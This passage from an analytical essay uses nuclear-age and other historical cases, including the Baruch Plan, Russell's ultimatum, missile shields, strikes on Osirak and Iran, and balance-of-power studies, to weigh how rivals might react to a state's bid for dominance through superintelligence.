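The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The test surprised most American planners. One American war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

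The United States next had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer and the government's scientific advisers opposed it in 1949 as unnecessary and morally wrong. Truman went ahead in January 1950, and the United States tested a device in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a less powerful thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a bomb of the more advanced type in November 1955.

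According to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. It still held 22,217 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and 3,748 in 2023.

### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government with an armed force that no state could resist, and saw the American monopoly as a brief chance to create one. In a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he recalled that after the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's proposals, he had urged that all the countries that favoured control should form an alliance and threaten the Soviets with war unless they joined and allowed inspection.

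Russell wrote that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. He thought that the Soviet army would overrun western Europe, that the first atomic bombs would have to fall there because Russia was out of range, and that most educated Europeans would die in labour camps. He still thought war worthwhile: "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established."

Scholars disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that calling for an attack is different from threatening one in the belief that the threat will work. On this reading, Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was a threat he expected to succeed, and the 1948 letter is the only place where he supported a threat he expected to fail. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, also defends him,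 on the grounds that he meant the threat to prevent a war and would have preferred a negotiated settlement. By contrast, the philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that threatening war hardly differs from calling for it when the ultimatum demands that a state give up its sovereignty.

Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only its right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist. Stalin would probably have disagreed, since foreign inspectors travelling freely could have weakened his control of the country. Russell said in 1959 that you cannot threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called, so whatever he hoped, the chance of war was roughly the chance that Stalin would refuse.

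His reasoning is stronger than it looks today. Suppose a war fought after both sides had large arsenals would be ten times as destructive as one in 1948, and Stalin had a one-in-five chance of yielding to the threat (both figures are invented). The expected destruction from making the threat would be 0.8 times that of an early war. If the threat removed all danger of the later war, it would be worth making as long as that war was more than 8 per cent likely. If it only halved the danger, the later war would have to be more than 16 per cent likely. The later war never came, but that does not prove its probability was below 8 per cent, and many people at the time would have put it much higher.

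The weak point in Russell's argument was the assumption that victory would bring a lasting world government. Armies would have had to occupy the Soviet Union and keep it from rearming, after a war that had ruined the countries best placed to help. Russell's information about timing was also poor. Military experts had told him that in a few years the West would be in a stronger position and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months after he wrote the letter.

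Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's aim of world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and going ahead without it if it refused, in the hope that it would join later. His plan avoided the ultimatum but would have left the Soviet bomb programme alone.

### Why the United States did not attack

Russell was not alone. Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay, who favoured using force before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States bomb Soviet atomic plants if Moscow would not accept the Baruch Plan. The Pentagon also prepared secret plans for nuclear attacks, some of which Perkins describes as surprise attacks. These plans do not show that the United States had decided to start a war, since governments routinely plan for wars they hope to avoid.

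For most of the period, the United States lacked the means to be confident of stopping the Soviet atomic programme by force. In 1947 it had 13 bombs, problems assembling and delivering them, and very poor information about where Soviet plants were. It had also sent most of its army home, while the Soviet Union kept about 175 divisions. Zaidi and Dafoe think even limited strikes would probably have led to a general war, with Europe occupied for at least a year and millions of Soviet deaths, although they admit they have no clear source for the casualty figures.

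The United States also lacked the will to attack. Voters wanted the troops home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. Many also believed that alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion. Officials who expected the monopoly to last for years felt no need to hurry, which helped to keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have made an attack more likely. Better monitoring may therefore not always calm a rivalry, because a leading state can learn from it that its advantage will soon end.

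Official debate became more open only after the monopoly had ended. In April 1950 NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace that August, the administration disowned the speech. The idea came back briefly in 1953, after the Soviet thermonuclear test, when President Eisenhower raised it. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to Truman, but he had left office that January.

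The United States did not start a preventive war during the four years when doing so was most tempting. This counts against the simplest prediction from theory, that a state will attack before it loses its advantage. It is weaker evidence about how states would respond to a bid for superintelligence, because the Americans expected to lose only their monopoly, while a state facing a rival's bid might also fear losing its independence.

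### A bid or an offer?

Baruch's authority would have had some features of a singleton in atomic energy. It would have owned the dangerous plants and led the world in atomic knowledge, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. But unlike a singleton, it could not have defended its supremacy, because it would have had no army and would have depended on the great powers to carry out any punishment. The consultants had proposed scattering the authority's plants because they thought it might collapse.

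The plan is better described as an offer to trade a temporary lead for a permanent system of control. Some supporters sincerely wanted to give up the bomb, but Baruch and his advisers would accept only a deal that required no substantial sacrifice from the United States. Russell's proposal was much closer to a true bid for dominance because it would have left one government with overwhelming force, but no state adopted it.

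Soviet officials saw little difference between the American offer and a bid for dominance. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly, and a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation thought that any international authority would probably really be American. An offer can therefore alarm a rival much as a bid would.

The American lead was also far from decisive. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would win him concessions, and he accepted international control partly because it was not winning them. The United States therefore resembled a leader with a large but incomplete advantage more than one that could dictate terms.

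### Would the arms race have come anyway?

Stalin launched his crash programme ten months before Baruch's speech, and Soviet spies had been collecting American atomic secrets since 1943. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko's recollection fits what Stalin did, but it is not proof, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The Soviet bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without Baruch's speech.

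American production supports the same conclusion. The stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, and most of that growth came too early to be a response to the Soviet test. It then grew fivefold in the next three years. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 3 million by mid-1946, and it came to rely on the bomb to defend Europe. It would have needed a substitute for a large army even without the talks.

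Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. Oppenheimer saw the American part in the failure as less inevitable. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and regretted that his government had not approached Soviet leaders directly. A better offer might have won a smaller deal, such as a limit on the number of weapons, but nobody made one.

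The failed talks may have made the race worse by discouraging another attempt at agreement. In October 1949 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two of the scientists advising on the hydrogen bomb, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. The UN talks ended the next month. After more than three years of fruitless negotiation, few officials can have expected much from another appeal to Moscow.

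The American attempt to control atomic weapons caused little of the arms race if it began with Baruch's speech. It caused a great deal if it includes building the bomb in secret from an ally and using it on Hiroshima, because those events prompted Stalin's crash programme. The United States built the bomb to win a war, so it makes sense to treat control as a separate, later project. A state that built a superintelligence to protect the world could not separate building it from seeking control, so its bid would be responsible for more of any resulting arms race than the Baruch Plan was for the nuclear one.

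### The damage and its causes

All four kinds of damage that a failed bid can leave behind appeared in these years. The arms buildup was by far the largest, though the plan did less to cause it than to cause the other three.

Trust was already falling before June 1946. The two countries had quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, and in early 1946 a Soviet spy ring came to light. The talks added modestly to the distrust, which had many other causes. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process, and each government could see that the other was playing to an audience.

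Damage to institutions is easier to trace. The UN's first attempt to control a weapon ended in a stalemate that lasted longer than the real negotiations. The alliance with Britain also suffered. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue working together on atomic energy after the war, but in April 1946 Truman refused to give the British practical help. Wu reports that he refused mainly because the agreement could not stay secret once public efforts at international control began. The refusal left a grievance, but it did not create another nuclear power, because Britain had already restarted its own project.

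The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade sharing even industrial information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. Because the talks failed, a ban that might have been temporary stayed in place until Congress relaxed it in 1954.

Hostility also grew, mostly because of events such as the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade. But the rejected plan contributed too, by giving people a reason to threaten war. Both Russell and Eliot wanted to turn Baruch's offer into an ultimatum. A generous proposal can have this effect because a rival's refusal looks like proof of bad intentions.

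Taken alone, the failure of the Baruch Plan was probably close to harmless. It damaged some institutions and made already bad US-Soviet relations slightly worse, but an arms race was coming anyway. This is reassuring only about similar proposals, which ask a rival to join a common system instead of trying to overpower that rival.

### Lessons and legacy

Several of the lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw for future technologies are relevant to protective bids. Radical plans can win official support when a new weapon is frightening enough, but the support may be shallow and come from people with incompatible aims. Policy is also likely to be muddled. For example, Groves was obsessed with secrecy, yet he approved the publication of a technical account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Attempts at cooperation carry risks too, since talks can reveal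 secrets, offend allies and raise hopes that later lead to blame. Even violent solutions such as preventive war can gain support.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. One difference makes the history look too reassuring as a guide to AI. Additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can be sure of retaliating, so the Soviet Union could become reasonably safe while still behind. They see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a state's power. After a failed bid for superintelligence, the weaker side might never feel that it had caught up enough.

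The failed plan's central idea, controlling nuclear materials instead of trying to keep scientific knowledge secret, became the basis of later efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1953 Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries would receive nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. Los Alamos later developed measuring instruments for the agency and trained its inspectors. The benefits were mixed, because some countries that received help, including India and Pakistan, went on to build bombs. It is also hard to credit the plan's failure with any of these benefits, because the designs would have existed even if Baruch had succeeded, and the weaker agency became possible only after Stalin's death.

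It may have been fortunate that the stronger version was never built. The authority the consultants proposed would have depended on owning the world's uranium, which experts in 1946 believed to be rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that, in Summerscales's view, controlling the mines was no longer workable. A protector founded in 1946 would have lost its main means of control within about ten years, and by then states would have been better able to build bombs than when they agreed to give them up.

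## Historical case evidence: missile shields and attacks on weapons programmes

Baruch's authority would have relied on the great powers to defend it and punish cheats. A protective singleton would itself have to survive any attack and stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons. The United States has attempted the first task on a national scale with missile shields, and Israel and the United States have attempted the second by bombing other countries' nuclear sites. Neither country was trying to become a singleton, so these cases are poor evidence of how often a whole bid would fail. They are better evidence of how rivals react when a state takes on part of a protector's work and only partly succeeds.

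### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) researched lasers, particle beams and orbiting rockets that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Reagan also offered to share the finished shield with the Soviet Union, which makes SDI the closest of these cases to a protective bid.

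The United States spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) over ten years and never deployed a shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration closed the programme and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles.

Soviet leaders had reason to worry even about a poor shield, because a defence that is nearly useless on its own can look like part of an attack. Suppose they had 1,000 warheads and the shield could stop 100. If the Soviet Union attacked first, the shield would make little difference. But if an American first strike had already destroyed 900 warheads, the shield could stop the remaining 100, and the United States would escape retaliation.

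At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. When Reagan repeated his offer to share the shield, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. The meeting ended without a deal.

The Soviet Union tried only briefly to match SDI. Pavel Podvig, an arms-control researcher who studied Soviet archival documents, found that Soviet planners soon turned to better missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat a shield more cheaply. Some of those projects outlived the Soviet Union. Podvig also concluded that SDI complicated arms control and was not decisive in ending the Cold War, though its admirers often claim it was.

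Much of the Soviet buildup would have happened without SDI. The Soviet arsenal had been growing for decades before 1983, and it began to shrink after about 1986, while SDI was still running. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed one that December. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had argued that the shield would not work. The failure to reach a deal at Reykjavik may have been a large loss, but American allies and many American officials disliked the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons, so a deal might have collapsed anyway.

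SDI damaged trust for a few years and led to a modest arms buildup as the Soviet Union developed countermeasures. The failure was nearly harmless, partly because the Soviet Union stopped believing in the programme.

### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation by limiting their missile defences. It allowed each to defend two sites, later only one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. If neither side could block retaliation, neither had to build more missiles to overwhelm a shield. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty because he wanted protection against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. The treaty ended in June 2002.

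Since then the United States has usually spent between $7 billion and $10 billion a year on missile defence of all kinds. Its defence against long-range missiles aimed at American territory consists mainly of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in slightly more than half of their tests. They might stop a small North Korean attack but could not stop a Russian one.

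Russia renounced START II the day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it had never come into force. President Vladimir Putin had called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and the two countries agreed new limits on their arsenals in 2002 and 2010. An observer in 2010 could reasonably have called the withdrawal harmless.

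That judgement would have been premature. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as Russia's answer to the end of the ABM Treaty. Russia would have built some new weapons anyway, because its heaviest missiles were old and had been made in Ukraine. The glider also grew out of Soviet work to counter SDI. But the cruise missile and the torpedo are hard to explain without American defences, since ordinary missiles are simpler and would do the same job if there were no defences to get past.

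China had more to fear from a small shield than Russia did. In 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. If American crews fired four interceptors at each warhead, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads, more than half of that force but less than 1 per cent of Russia's. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads of all kinds. China had also started building about 300 new missile silos, and in 2021 it tested a glider that flew round the world on a path that could avoid the interceptors in Alaska.

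Chinese officials have long complained about missile defence, but China also had other reasons to expand its nuclear arsenal. It had become much richer, it wanted the standing of a great power, and it feared American intervention in a war over Taiwan. The arsenal grew fastest almost twenty years after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, which fits these causes at least as well as it fits missile defence. The American withdrawal ended a treaty that had lasted thirty years and contributed to two arms buildups, but most of the hostility that followed had other sources, above all Ukraine.

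### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived Reagan's aim in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against attacks by Russia and China as well as by smaller powers. That May he said the system, which he named Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion, take about three years and stop close to 100 per cent of missiles.

The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion on the US missile shield, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). The programme's staff briefed the budget office only four months after the office published its estimate, so the two figures may describe different systems.

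Interceptors in orbit are the most ambitious part of the plan. Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, reports that the cost depends mostly on the interceptors. Scoles, in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, notes that the necessary constellation does not yet exist. The constellation would have to be large because an interceptor in low orbit keeps moving round the Earth, while a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so nearly all the interceptors are out of reach when a missile takes off. If one in 500 were in range (an invented figure), a rival that added ten missiles at one base would force the United States to add 5,000 interceptors. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the project on technical and financial grounds.

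By October 2026, Golden Dome's aim seemed more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against rogue attacks and strikes meant to kill the country's leaders. Congress had not yet passed the bill to fund the work in 2027. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the programme's head has warned that the effort would probably end without more money.

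Golden Dome could therefore stall partway, and America's rivals may by then have prepared for the version Trump promised. Suppose Russia wants to be sure that 100 warheads would get through. It needs 200 if the shield stops half of them, and 1,000 if the shield stops nine-tenths. A cautious planner will prepare for the better shield. If Russia builds 1,000 warheads and Congress then cancels the project, Russia will have 900 more than it needs.

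Nobody can yet say whether this is happening, though the clearest damage so far is to trust. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as deeply destabilising. That October Russia announced a long test flight of its nuclear-powered cruise missile, but it had been developing the missile for years. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier because of the war in Ukraine, so Golden Dome did not end the treaty, but it gives Russia and China an argument against a new one.

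### Israel's strike on Osirak

In 1975 Iraq agreed to buy a research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started up. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it fought an American-led coalition over Kuwait ten years later, and many American officials have credited the raid for this.

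Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the Osirak reactor would have given Iraq a bomb by then. A small, advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and Reiter cites vastly different estimates of how much the reactor could have made.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |
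| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq (1979) | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |

Even the low estimates assume that Iraq could have avoided detection. Reiter thinks this unlikely, because French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors would have come as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If France had noticed, it could have stopped supplying fuel.

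After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Jafar thought it would be easier to deceive inspectors from inside. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories.

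The size of the later programme is well established. The inspector David Kay told the Senate in 1991 that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers had taken part, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. It is less clear why the programme grew, because much of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who may have wanted to justify themselves or please their new hosts. One of them, Imad Khadduri, told Ynetnews that his colleagues had only been "dabbling" with calculations before the raid. He said that afterwards they expected an order to make the bomb, and that it soon came.

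*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on several new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. USC Dornsife quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". The programme that followed was very inefficient, but in her judgement it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability by 1991.

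Tamsett argues that Iraq's failure to produce a bomb by 1991 proves that the raid worked. Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium and could not solve the resulting problems in time. Foreign suppliers also became more cautious. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, point out that France refused to help Iraq's programme after the raid, and the Arms Control Association reports that by 1985 Iraq knew it could not buy a replacement reactor.

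Amos Yadlin flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), published by the Israeli institute INSS, he accepts that destroying a reactor can delay a determined government's bomb by only a few years. He argues that Iraq lost much more time because later events diverted its attention and money. However, those events included two wars with the United States, and the raid did not cause either.

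Reiter replies to Tamsett that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case, because it had not solved several design problems common to plutonium and uranium bombs. He is persuasive about Osirak itself. But Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted the reactor mainly to gain experience for a larger one outside international control. The raid may have delayed that second reactor, which neither inspectors nor France could have stopped as easily as Osirak.

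Saddam probably already wanted a bomb before the raid. He was at war with Iran, and by one disputed account he had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. The raid most likely changed the speed and secrecy of the work. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994, but Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors before it reached that point. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, people might now consider the Osirak raid a disaster.

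Osirak shows two of the four kinds of damage: a hidden arms buildup and harm to an institution. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq for ten years but missed most of the buildup, so other governments believed the danger had passed.

### Studies of many attacks

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, the coalition failed to find much of Iraq's programme.

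The peacetime result rests on only two strikes, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel chose targets that it thought it could destroy, so strikes against harder targets would probably do worse. Kreps and Fuhrmann also note that attacks have worked best long before a threat was imminent, when they are hardest to justify under international law. A protector would face the same choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late with a smaller chance of success.

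A country can cancel a modest delay by working faster after an attack. Suppose it is ten years from a bomb and a strike destroys three years of work. It then has thirteen years of work left at the old pace, so working 30 per cent faster would cancel the delay. Iraq increased its scientific staff more than seventeenfold, but its pace rose much less because of the inefficiency that Braut-Hegghammer describes.

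In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A country partway to making its own nuclear material may either give up or try harder. A country that can already make the material will rebuild fastest, and it has scientists and officials with a stake in continuing. She placed Iran in this last group and warned in 2011 that an attack could lead it to acquire a weapon sooner. She presents this pattern as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it.

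The prospect of retaliation does not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear sites or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and they accepted serious consequences to do so. This supports the theoretical prediction that fear of a rival's future power leads to resistance. It also suggests that threats to sabotage an AI project may be more credible than the critics in the debate over deterrence think, at least if the attacker does not face a nuclear power.

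### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). This is a setback for Iran, which needs such plants to produce more material for a bomb.

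After the strikes, it was unclear what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. Just before the war, Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Murphy reports that Iran has not revealed what happened to this stock. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that inspectors had lost track of it for a year and a half.

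Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In the last quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency is increasingly concerned about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

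The first campaign did not resolve the attackers' concerns either. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear facilities.

Iran blames the attackers for the loss of inspection. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the agency's board that holding Iran responsible would confuse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026), from the Associated Press, adds that Iran still promises to resume its full obligations when conditions allow. The Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Both positions can be sincere, since an attacker could use an inspector's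 report on the uranium's location to choose targets.

Iran's intentions are harder to judge than its access policy. American intelligence agencies assessed in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said that if he could go back to the 1990s, he would support building a bomb. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. A strike killed him in February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

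The Levant Files' *Iran's Nuclear Red Line Under Pressure* (2026) reports that Hassan Ghashghavi, the spokesman for parliament's security commission, sees growing support for a change of doctrine, although his exact words are unconfirmed and Iran has announced no such change. Isfahani's opinion article *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (2026) goes further, arguing that Iran is racing for a bomb. Its strongest evidence concerns missiles. Iran used to limit their range to 2,000 kilometres, but in March 2026 it fired two towards Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, though it denied the launch. In October the new leader's website promised a response to threats "with no geographical limit". Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026) describes a more cautious shift, from keeping the ability to build a bomb to keeping others guessing.

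Some of this would have happened without the strikes. Iran had started enriching to 60 per cent in 2021, three years after the United States left the agreement that limited its programme, and had already removed some of the inspectors' cameras. Iranian officials were also talking openly in 2024 about changing their nuclear doctrine. But inspectors were still visiting the main enrichment plants until June 2025, so most of what they can no longer see is due to the strikes and Iran's reaction to them. The strikes also strengthened the argument inside Iran that only a bomb would prevent the next attack.

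The strikes on Iran have already been followed by broken trust, a weaker inspection system and deeper hostility. Whether a nuclear buildup also follows depends on what Iran does with the missing uranium. The strikes may have delayed the programme by years if the uranium is buried under rubble, but by much less if Iran moved it to a small secret plant. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq because its sites were dispersed and perhaps partly unknown, and because it had the experts to rebuild them.

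### Partial measures that helped

Force worked best in Syria. Israel destroyed the reactor there in 2007 and said nothing publicly. Yadlin says this silence allowed President Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, later captured the site during the civil war. The war had causes unrelated to the raid and would probably have happened anyway, so without the strike the group might have captured a working reactor. But Syria was an unusually easy case. It had concentrated its facilities in one place, as Fuhrmann and Kreps note. It also depended on North Korean help and never visibly rebuilt.

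Limited defences can help too. In April 2024 Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of the roughly 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in a single night. Because the damage was slight, Israel could answer with a small strike, and the exchange then stopped for several months. Such a shield protects a country against one kind of attack and does not threaten a large nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

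Suppliers and inspectors restrained Iraq before 1981 with far fewer drawbacks than a military attack. France refused to sell Iraq a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, and offered Osirak instead. France also developed a fuel that was much less useful for weapons. Reiter concludes that diplomacy, inspections and sanctions have done more than military action to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But Iraq's later programme grew while inspectors were looking elsewhere, which shows that inspections can miss a weapons programme.

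North Korea is also a mixed case. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and the promise of two power reactors. Braut-Hegghammer cites the agreement as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. The freeze lasted about eight years, but during that time North Korea secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium, and it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

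## Statistical evidence: how often bids for dominance fail, and what follows

Between the 1520s and 1945, rulers of Spain, France and Germany made about six attempts to dominate Europe, and all of them failed. In ancient China and around the Mediterranean, similar attempts produced empires. Counting such cases gives a base rate, which here is the share of comparable past attempts that failed. The rate depends heavily on which cases are counted, and none of the rulers in these cases was trying to protect humanity.

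### Coalitions against the strongest power

Political scientists call it balancing when states ally or arm to stop another state from dominating them all. Jack Levy and William Thompson tested how regularly this happened by studying great-power coalitions since 1495. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, reports a strong pattern on land, where great powers generally balanced against states that threatened to dominate Europe.

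*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) found that great powers mostly did not form coalitions against the leading naval power, and did so much less often than against the leading land power. When naval strength was more concentrated in one country, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and great powers were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

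Britain led the world at sea for most of the nineteenth century without trying to govern France or Russia. Its rivals were tolerating a limited kind of leadership, so its example doesn't mean that sea powers succeeded where land powers failed. Rivals might also tolerate a company or state that sold AI services to everyone, at least for a while, but a protector that claimed the right to close other countries' laboratories would look much more like a land power.

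### Systems in which one power prevailed

Most theories of balancing come from European history. *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) collects eight studies of other places and periods, including Assyria, Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and the Americas before and after Columbus. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. They count an alliance as balancing only if it aims to stop a state that could dominate the whole system, so joining that state against a local enemy does not count.

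These cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) describes the book's wider survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. Balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and Europe was unusual in never having a single dominant power. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Daniel Nexon concludes from four books on the subject that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory.

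Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing can fail. Every threatened state benefits if another state stops the bidder, so distant states wait and nearby ones may submit to avoid destruction. The bidder can bribe some of its opponents and turn them against each other. States may also misjudge who the real threat is, and a coalition against an old hegemon can clear the way for a new one. Copying the leader's reforms would help, but powerful people at home often lose from them. An empire that governs its conquests well can also use their resources to make more.

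These findings need two corrections before they apply to a protective bid. The first is a stricter standard of success. Rome dominated most of its system but never controlled the Parthian Empire or many of the German tribes. That was good enough for an empire, but a protector that left a rival like Parthia outside its control could not stop that rival from building a dangerous AI.

The other correction is for how long dominance lasts. Because a successful bid can bring centuries of dominance, one power may dominate for half of history even though few bids succeed. Suppose a region has one bid every hundred years, the first nine fail, and the tenth creates an empire that lasts a thousand years. The region has then spent half of its two thousand years under one power, even though only one bid in ten succeeded.

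### The rule of succession

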